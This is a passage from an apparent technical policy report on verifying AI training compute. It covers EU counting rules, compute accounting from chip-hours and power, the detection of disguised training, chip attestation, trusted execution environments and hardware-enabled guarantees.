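All of these sums cover only pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the rest made little difference. Pretraining's share has since fallen. Beam's reinforcement learning occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks. That is roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as its pretraining used. If those chips averaged just 12% of their 16-bit peak, Beam's total training compute would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

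Around four-fifths of the chips in that stage generated answers, and the rest updated the weights. A count that includes only the updates can miss nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Generating each move took about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP, and learning from it took about 10¹¹ FLOP, or 0.2% as much.

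In 2020 Brundage and colleagues had complained that there was no standard way to report compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now supply one for models near the EU threshold. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions:

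| Work | Does it count towards the EU total? |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training a larger model in order to distil it into this one | No |
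| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and lets providers use either method. The estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so the true figure could be above the threshold even if a provider honestly reports one just below it.

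Some of the exclusions are easy to justify. Nobody can say how much a failed experiment contributed to a later model, and counting safety tests would discourage developers from running them. The exclusion for distillation is more worrying. A developer could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a model it never releases, then use that model's output to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. The compute used to generate private training data would count, but the compute used to train the larger model would not. DeepSeek-V3 shows how small the reported part can be. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from the R1 series of models, and lists only 5,000 chip-hours for everything after pretraining and the extension to longer documents. DeepSeek states that its total also leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

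A related problem is that a small amount of additional compute can improve an existing model. Tülu 405B, from the research institute Ai2, builds on Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of its additional training took about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. That stage raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most modifications will use far less.

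In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats training compute as a stopgap until better measures of capability mature. Erben and colleagues say they generally agree with the Forum's technical advice. They too would ignore discarded branches and count only the final run. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. They are stricter than the Forum about work tied closely to the model in training, such as running a larger model to supply its targets during distillation.

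These rules suit a law that uses compute as a rough guide to how capable a model is. They would work much less well for an agreement to limit training, because a developer could label a forbidden run "exploratory research". *Piccolo* (2026) reports compute more simply. It multiplies the chip-hours of all 647 training attempts in one stage of a project, about 6,300 in total, by the chip's reference speed to get 2.8×10²¹ FLOP. This is deliberately an overestimate, since no chip runs at its peak. But the method requires no utilisation figure and no judgement about which attempts contributed to the final model, which leaves a verifier less to dispute. However, as with Beam, a limit set on this basis would penalise developers with inefficient clusters.

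### Meters inside the chip

If the chip counted its own operations, the parties would no longer need to estimate utilisation. Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters, which track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. Engineers use them to find out why a program is running slowly. The person reading them normally owns the chip and wants an accurate reading, so Nvidia had little reason to protect them from the owner. They are accessible through the chip's firmware interfaces, and a dishonest owner who controls the surrounding software could change a reading before it reaches the verifier. Ansari judges adapted counters to be the cheapest form of metering but the least secure against cheating, and would use them first for domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

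Other proposals would add purpose-built circuits. In one by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables essential circuitry until it receives a new signed licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari puts the extra chip area at less than 1%. This overhead seems small, although it doesn't include redesigning and testing the chip. A cheat would have to defeat many blocks, but they would have no enclosure to protect them from physical access. An alternative is to put the meter in a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof case.

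Any of these meters would count more than the legal definitions cover. The total would include recomputation, failed runs and every unrelated job on the chip, and it would not show which model an operation was for. To compare the reading with a declared training run, the verifier would still need records of what the chip was doing and when.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness grades, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

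## Showing that no undeclared training run took place

Chips that can reliably count their own operations are years away. Until then, a verifier has to judge from other evidence whether a data centre had enough spare computing capacity for an undeclared run. In compute accounting, the verifier takes the amount of computation the chips could have done and subtracts the declared work it has confirmed.

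Some chip-hours always remain unaccounted for, because chips crash, wait for repairs and stand idle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore aim only to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Even that is hard, because a chip's rate of computation can't be read directly from a measurement. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to account for chip use: counting chip-hours, inferring operations from energy, and matching each workload's physical signature.

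### Counting chip-hours

The verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, for example with sealed electricity meters on the unit that feeds each server. It then works out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier has to assume high utilisation. If the prover's engineers were better than the verifier supposed, they would finish the declared work early and have chips free for an undeclared run.

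Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. It trains only one model, at 35% utilisation, and honestly declares the total, about 5.4×10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier doesn't know the utilisation and thinks a very good team could have reached 50%. At 50%, the declared work would have needed only 30.2 million chip-hours. The verifier therefore can't rule out that the other 13 million were used for an undeclared run of about 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold.

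The verifier can't dismiss this, because a developer that reached 50% and spent the 13 million hours on a secret model would submit the same declaration and the same chip-hours.

The gap shrinks as the verifier learns more about how fast the run could have gone:

| Highest utilisation the verifier must allow for | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours left over | What they could hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
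| 60% | 25.2 million | 18.0 million | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 30.2 million | 13.0 million | 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 45% | 33.6 million | 9.6 million | 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 37.8 million | 5.4 million | 7.7×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 37% | 40.9 million | 2.3 million | 3.1×10²⁴ FLOP |

The largest run a developer could hide equals the site's capacity at peak speed, here 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, multiplied by the gap between the verifier's ceiling on utilisation and the actual utilisation. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ceiling has to be within 6.5 percentage points of actual utilisation. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would have to be within 1.3 points. Shorter accounting periods don't help, because a developer can save a checkpoint of its hidden run and continue in the next period.

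To narrow the range, Baker and colleagues suggest looking at what developers have achieved on similar workloads and clusters, and modelling how fast the declared work could run in theory. The verifier could also help an inefficient prover reach the assumed speed. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which rival states may dislike, but think the possible gains are limited because training commonly reaches about 50% of the chips' peak already. Beam's main training stage, however, used only about 13% of its chips' 16-bit peak, so a verifier that assumed 50% could explain only about a quarter of the chip-hours.

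The method fails if a developer inflates its declarations. If the developer in the example had used 4×10²⁵ FLOP on the declared model and 1.4×10²⁵ on a secret one, it could declare all 5.4×10²⁵ as a single run. The calculation would give the same result as it did for the honest developer. Hiding a second run therefore gives a developer a reason to overstate a model's compute, even though avoiding a legal threshold would require understating it. The verifier has to confirm the declared work independently, usually by rerunning samples of it, before subtracting it.

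### Inferring operations from energy

Every operation uses some energy, so a power meter ought to reveal how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues express the total as an integral:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) *dt*

Here *P* is the power draw at time *t* and *e* is the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. In practice, the verifier divides the period into short intervals, multiplies the energy used in each by the chip's efficiency at the time, and adds up the results. It compares the total with

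operations accounted for = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

The ratio allows for repeated operations, which use energy but don't appear in the declared total. The cautious choice is to set it to 1, which assumes no repeats, but that penalises honest developers. If the developer in the example recalculated the whole forward pass to save memory, its chips performed about 7.2×10²⁵ operations, a third more than it declared. The unexplained 1.8×10²⁵ would again exceed the EU threshold. An agreement could cap the ratio in advance, but this would make training somewhat less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repeats, so the method suits it better.

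The larger difficulty is *e*, because the prover can change how much energy an operation needs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Multiplying 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers were multiplied. Multiplying zeros takes little energy because few transistors have to switch. The chip's overhead, meaning its power draw when it isn't computing, could be between about 60 and 101 watts.

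A cheat can exploit both ranges. It runs the declared work on cheap numbers, keeps the overhead low, and spends the saved energy on hidden work. The verifier can't object, because honest work on expensive numbers would have drawn just as much power. The most that the energy reading allows the cheat to hide is

hidden operations = (*D* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) + Δ*E*) ÷ *r*_hidden

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy that each could have taken, Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and *r*_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation needs. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

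Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. Their worst case is 1.16, for a machine whose declared work takes up 42% of its capacity. The share can exceed 1 because a cheat may run the hidden work on 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed. Their A100 figures give about 1.0 at the 35% utilisation in the 20,000-chip example. The chip-hour method left only 0.15 unexplained, partly because, unlike the power calculation, it was based on the assumption that no work could run faster than 50% of the 16-bit peak.

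These are upper limits, and a real cheat might not reach them, so Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In each pair, one run did only the declared work, using numbers that take more energy to process. The other did the same work with numbers that take less energy, and added hidden 8-bit operations. The largest hidden load was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the weakness isn't just theoretical.

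A verifier can improve on this, but each improvement depends on further conditions:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added in turn | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
| --- | --- |
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It has rerun the declared work and measured its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as realistic 8-bit language-model work | 0.071 |
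| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The 0.34 holds only if the verifier can also observe the prover's clock speed, which affects the energy each operation takes. Otherwise the limit remains near 1. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. The 0.071 is based on measurements of a single layer from one language model. If 0.059 held across the 20,000 chips, the unexplained part would be about 9×10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues offer no such calculation for a whole facility, because a prover could choose how to spread its declared work across chips. Their energy readings also came from the chip's own counter, and an external meter would have additional sources of error.

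All these limits assume that the prover ran the work it declared. An operation that the prover declares but never performs frees as much as 2.19 picojoules. That is almost enough for one realistic hidden operation, which took at least 2.53 picojoules.

A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also record the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip's power precisely could require redesigned servers with thousands of extra components between the chips and their power supplies.

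### Matching the signature of each workload

A verifier can also use the pattern of a chip's activity over time. It works out what pattern of power draw or data traffic each declared workload should produce, either by running the workload on similar chips or by modelling it. It then accepts only those chip-hours whose recorded pattern matches:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected signature of a verified workload

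This doesn't require an estimate of utilisation, but it assumes that different work produces different signatures and that a cheat can't imitate permitted work. Baker and colleagues worry that a prover might compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. A prover could also hide a secret run by inflating its declaration, if the secret run resembled the declared one. For example, a developer could say that a 60-day training run took 90 days and use the last 30 days to train something else in the same way.

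Research on workload signatures has mostly addressed the easier task of telling broad types of work apart. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites, from studies of data such as the MIT Supercloud dataset, applies only when nobody is hiding the training. Three studies from 2026 tested attempts to disguise training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of GPU, in servers with up to eight chips. The workloads included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulation and video rendering. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them.

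Those readings reach the verifier through the prover's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypassed that software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways.

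A probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked what a single meter for the whole facility could detect. In a large training run, the chips repeat a cycle about once a second, computing together and then exchanging results while drawing less power. This gives the site's power draw a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or networks become congested, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that tracks a slowly changing frequency. They tested it on simulated power data because they had no recordings from a real facility.

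| Study | Where the measurement comes from | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% classified correctly | 92% detected on average for disguises new to the classifier; 43–87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on one chip's power cables | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises new to the classifier; 48–88% for the fourth |
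| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated facility meter | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid 73% of windows, but a day's monitoring caught 87% of runs |

The hardest disguises for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier came from an attacker who could study it. In one, the attacker placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training never filled most of either. In another, the attacker ran a copy of the classifier alongside the work and switched to something harmless whenever the copy began to indicate training. Such disguises evaded the original classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on but still missed many of the attacker's new ones. A real verifier might not see a new disguise until someone had already used it.

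In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the clearest sign of training was a dip in the chip's current as it updated the model's weights, a step it spends mostly waiting for memory. The disguise that worked best mixed a lot of inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and so makes the dip very short. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. This disguise is also less worrying for an agreement about large runs, because LoRA is better suited to adjusting an existing model than to training a large new one from scratch.

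Disguises usually slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. With those losses, the 13 million unexplained chip-hours in the example would leave room for a hidden run of 7×10²⁴ to 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP, so only the disguises that slow training most would keep it below the EU threshold. A verifier that knows which disguises are available can therefore learn more from signatures and chip-hours together than from either alone.

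The best disguise against the facility meter was to vary how much work the chips did between exchanges, which broke up the rhythm. This didn't slow the chips, but in an experiment with a very small language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. That might deter a company, but it wouldn't bring the run under a compute limit. Of the 200 simulated runs that used this disguise, 26 escaped detection for a day, and the detection test would never have flagged 25 of those, however long it continued.

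The meter can be simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third, because it smoothed away a rhythm that repeated about once a second. A battery between the chips and the meter could be used to hide this rhythm without slowing the training. The verifier could respond by moving the meter between the battery and the chips, but if the battery were inside the server racks, the meter would have to be much closer to the chips.

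False alarms are another problem. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Rahman and Tajdari have since reported that their classifier mistakes other work for training about 3% of the time. If all 20,000 chips were answering queries and the classifier judged each chip in 30-second windows, it would raise about 73,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to look for alarms that persisted for hours across many chips. A facility meter produces far fewer readings, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, or even a chip's own power controller, can create a power rhythm similar to that of training.

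These detectors are most useful for checking a site that claims to do no training. At a site that openly trains models, the verifier needs to know whether all the training belongs to the declared run, and none of the three studies tested whether a detector can show this. Reinforcement learning is hard to detect even at a site that claims to do only inference, because most of the chips, around four-fifths in Beam's case, are doing inference and a detector would correctly label them that way.

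Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the network instead of trying to identify what the chips are computing. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast links to one another but a connection to the outside that is fast enough for text and too slow for the data that chips exchange in large training runs. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code. The restriction would not stop the chips from generating answers for reinforcement learning, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make verification harder generally.

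### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

The accounting covers only known chips, however well it works. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that guarantee processors sealed in with the AI chips could verify that nobody had ever trained a model above a compute threshold on a particular set of chips. That would be much stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't cover chips outside the set.

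A hidden site could be quite small. About 800 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is 100 servers of the kind the K2 Team used, and well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues define as large-scale use. The chips could be in their own building or in an undeclared part of a known data centre, so inspectors at known sites should also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

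Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and a developer could link several small ones to train a single model. But the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Governments could record new chips in a registry as they leave the factory and ask owners to declare existing ones. Inspectors would then count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none left. The registry could miss very few chips. If it covered 99.9% of a fleet of a million, the missing 1,000 would still be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year.

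Other sources of evidence have to cover what the registry misses, especially chips that were smuggled or bought before it existed. Satellite and infrared images can reveal large sites by their buildings and heat. Intelligence agencies can look for smaller ones, and people who build, supply or staff a secret site can report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send employees regularly to an office that the verifier controls, so that a visit there doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower.

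A developer might also split a forbidden run between unexplained chip-hours at a known site and a small hidden cluster, with each part too small to raise an alarm. Baker and colleagues propose setting the alarm threshold for each part at half the overall limit. In the 20,000-chip example, the verifier would then have to bring the unexplained compute below 5×10²⁴ FLOP, which requires knowing the highest achievable utilisation to within about three percentage points.

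## Having the chips sign a record of what they ran

In compute accounting, the verifier infers what the chips did from power readings, running hours and the prover's declarations. The verifier would have to infer much less if each chip kept a record of its own work and signed it in a way the prover couldn't forge. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chip could eventually give smaller margins of error than other methods. Nvidia's current chips can already sign a record of the software they loaded, but a verifier needs to know much more than that.

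### How a chip shows what software it loaded

Remote attestation lets a verifier check the software on a distant machine without relying on the machine's owner. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the parts, which fit together like this:

1. The manufacturer burns a different secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. Nobody should be able to read the key out, including the chip's owner. This key and the circuits that use it form the root of trust, which the verifier has to trust without further proof.
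2. At power-on, the chip runs a short program from memory that nobody can rewrite. Before handing control to the next layer of software, this program takes a hash of that layer. Each layer does the same for the one above it, up through the firmware to the operating system.
3. The chip combines the hashes into one running value, called a measurement.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the measurement into a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
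5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should produce.

The rule for combining the hashes is

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

If the prover changes one line of the firmware, the final value changes too. The prover can't correct it afterwards, because software can add to the running value but not overwrite it. The random number prevents the prover from reusing a good report after loading different software.

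Secure boot prevents the wrong software from running, which measuring software doesn't do. The chip blocks any layer that lacks a valid signature from an approved party, normally the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as a prerequisite for on-chip verification. They note that hardware often lets its owner switch it off, so a verifier would want a firmware update that removes the option.

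Nvidia produces the reference values for its GPUs when it builds each version of the driver and start-up firmware, and distributes them from a repository it runs. A page from the internet standards body IETF shows that the repository also covers network cards and the switches that connect GPUs. Intel explains that on a server with an Intel processor, one service checks the processor and a separate Nvidia service checks the GPU.

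Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier gets back, including the driver version, the firmware version, whether the measurements match the reference values and whether the random number is the right one. A verifier could learn that a particular H100 was running driver 550.90.07 with unmodified firmware, but not whether it was used to train a model that day. The reference files also give many measurements generic numbered names, so an outsider can confirm that one of these measurements matches but can't tell which software it covers.

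### Training inside a trusted execution environment

Even after a successful attestation, the machine's operator might read the model's weights or alter the program while it runs. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent both. Its current form is a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operator never holds. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends this protection to GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested it on a server with eight B200 chips. The system encrypts the data and commands that pass between the processor and the GPUs, and the traffic between GPUs. A GPU releases its encryption keys only after attestation succeeds.

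Encrypting traffic between GPUs used to make protected training very slow. Chips pool their corrections at every training step, often in many small messages, and each message has to be encrypted, authenticated and decrypted. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that grouping the messages helped a great deal but still left their largest model three times slower. Asad and Grunseid's figures are much better:

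| Study | Training job | Time per step, relative to an unprotected run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs | Average across their test models | 8.68 times |
| | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 times |
| | GPT-2-XL, messages grouped | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Standard model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 1.13 times |
| | The same model, 8-bit | 1.24 times |
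| | Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights, 16-bit or lower | 1.11 times |

The two teams used different models and divided the work among the chips differently, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. On a cluster of 20,000 chips, steps that take 11% to 13% longer would be equivalent to losing about 2,000 to 2,300 chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that verification hardware could typically add 1–2% to costs without being a significant burden, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, the overhead of protected training is too high for a regulator to impose but would be acceptable under a treaty. The overhead for inference is only 1–3% when the software is set up well.

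These figures come from a single server, whereas large training runs use hundreds or thousands. Asad and Grunseid did not measure jobs that span servers, which are harder to protect. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential Computing blocks this, so data must pass through the ordinary processors at each end, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. The K2 Team's H200s each had a network connection of 50 gigabytes a second. If their data had to take the same path, each chip could use only about a fifth of its connection. A new standard for connecting devices securely, TDISP, would let data bypass the processors again, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested doesn't yet support it.

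Confidential Computing also disables detailed GPU profiling, because profiling could leak protected data. A verifier would therefore lose one of the best tools for checking the chips' utilisation.

Cloud companies sell these features to customers who distrust the operator of the machine. In a verification agreement, the operator is usually the party being checked, and may also have written the software. The features can still help two parties that distrust each other. Both can send encrypted data to a program they have read in advance, and the hardware signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot kept the details of AI safety tests confidential.

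### From loaded software to a trained model

A verifier who has confirmed that an approved training program started inside a protected virtual machine still doesn't know what data the program read, how long it ran, which weights it produced or what else the hardware was doing. The measurement may also omit some settings. If the program takes the name of its dataset from one of these, the attestation will be identical whatever it trains on. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, and notes that they featured heavily in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits.

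The operator could also start a second virtual machine on the same hardware. Neither machine can observe the other, so the attestation for the first would remain accurate. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre, used this way, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days, which assumes the chips run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 290 days, and reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ would take about eight years.

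*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype that links a finished model to its training. It runs in a protected virtual machine with one H100. The program hashes the model design, the training settings and each piece of data as it reads them, then trains the model and hashes the resulting weights. The signed report contains these hashes and the verifier's challenge. The verifier can compare the hashes with reference values without seeing the prover's data or weights.

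Large datasets make this difficult because they don't fit in protected memory. The training program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the prover could swap them after an initial check. The prototype therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and multiplies the results together:

fingerprint = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

Here *h* converts a record *d* and its position in the dataset into a large number, and the arithmetic uses a finite number system so that the product stays short. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random sampling doesn't affect the fingerprint. Including the position prevents the prover from secretly swapping two records. A record that the program reads twice enters the product twice, so an undeclared extra pass through the data would change the fingerprint.

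That last property could help verify compute claims. If the developer disclosed the settings behind the signed hashes, a verifier could use the formula 6*ND* to calculate that run's compute without trusting the declared token count.

The measurements added less than 11% to the time common operations took in the same protected environment. They could add much more when data had to be read from disk. Calculating statistics for one full dataset took 577 minutes instead of 332, although the extra time almost disappeared when the data fitted in memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues demonstrated full training only on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, about a three-thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. They also left physical attacks out of scope.

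For older GPUs, which have no trusted execution environment, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes storing and updating the model in a protected area of the CPU. Untrusted GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, and the protected program checks a random sample of their results by recalculating them. The proposal is for differentially private training, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any individual's data. It would be slow for the largest models, because hundreds of gigabytes of corrections would have to pass into the protected area at every step.

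### Certificates for every job

A prover can run an honest job in a protected environment and a secret one outside it. Baker and colleagues therefore outline workload certificates, which the chips would produce for every job. Secure boot would first restrict the chips to approved system software. The prover would then declare whether each job was training or inference, and which parts of memory would hold the weights and the data.

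The system software would check the declaration against what the job actually did. For example, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights during training, so the memory declared to hold the weights should be involved in that exchange. Inspecting the files a job produces isn't enough, because a prover could hide the real weights inside output that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open research problem. A prover might also add chips that lack the approved software to the cluster and use them for unrecorded work. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from its neighbours before exchanging data with them.

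The prover could still delete any certificate it didn't want the verifier to see. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose this, which could be used together:

- The chip keeps a count of its certificates that can only go up. If the count is 412 and the prover hands over 411, one is missing.
- The chip stores the certificates in memory that loses its contents without power. The verifier also gives it a password at start-up and asks for it later, to confirm that the chip has stayed on.
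- Each certificate records the chip-hours used. If the verifier knows how many chips there are and that they ran almost continuously, the certificates have to add up to the expected total.
- The chip sends its certificates to the verifier and restricts its own functions unless it receives confirmation in time.

If the certificates were reliable, the verifier could add up the recorded chip-hours instead of estimating utilisation, which was the main problem in the 20,000-chip example.

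All of this depends on the approved software staying in place between checks. A chip could keep a second counter that increases whenever it runs without that software, or the verifier could demand attestations at random times. Baker and colleagues cite a 2023 open-source version of workload certificates with limited functions. Ansari still lists workload attestation as "requires R&D".

To support a claim such as "the run used only the 3,000 chips at site B", the certificates would also have to show where each chip was and which others it was connected to. Ping-based location checks measure the round-trip time of a signal between a trusted server and a chip. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can't make the answer arrive faster than the signal can travel, though they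 can delay it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) reports that, of the methods CSET's researchers reviewed, only these checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the researchers' simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, though the latter also have serious limitations. To verify connections, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links so that components can identify one another, which could show how many chips a cluster contained. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how to attest the network devices themselves.

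### A separate processor to watch the AI chip

With workload certificates, the AI chip reports on its own work. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would give that job to a separate guarantee processor. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, this processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. It has access to all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. The guarantee processor's design is public so that any party can examine it. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the guarantee processor.

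Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip. The processors in a cluster could then authenticate one another, combine their records, and sign a statement that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total. The same hardware could check other claims after a software update, which is why it is called flexible.

How strong the enclosure needs to be depends on whether the promise covers past or future work. Petrie and Aarne say a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past work, provided nobody could open large numbers of them unnoticed. A promise about future work would need an enclosure that erases the secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip if anyone breaks in, because a state that had decided to leave an agreement wouldn't care about broken seals.

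Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build new hardware into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation; can't be added to existing chips |
| Add hardware to existing chips | Quicker, and less dependent on the manufacturer | Easier for an attacker to separate from the chip |
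| Change the firmware | Quick, and needs no new parts | Relies on the chip's existing security; hard for outsiders to audit |
| Change ordinary software | Also quick to introduce | An owner can easily modify or replace it |

They favour replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. Another company might be able to build this card without the chip maker's help, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. However, the card would miss traffic on the links inside each server, which bypass it. The K2 Team deliberately kept its heaviest traffic on those links.

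Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning to build. Built-in hardware could not have met that date. They estimated that adding it to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for leading models. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the process would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033.

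Little working hardware exists so far. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, a much simpler device than a full guarantee processor. They say future work should include a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of the chip's calculations and automatic checks on that record. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in FlexHEG research grants in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms generally.

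### Objections to trusting the chips

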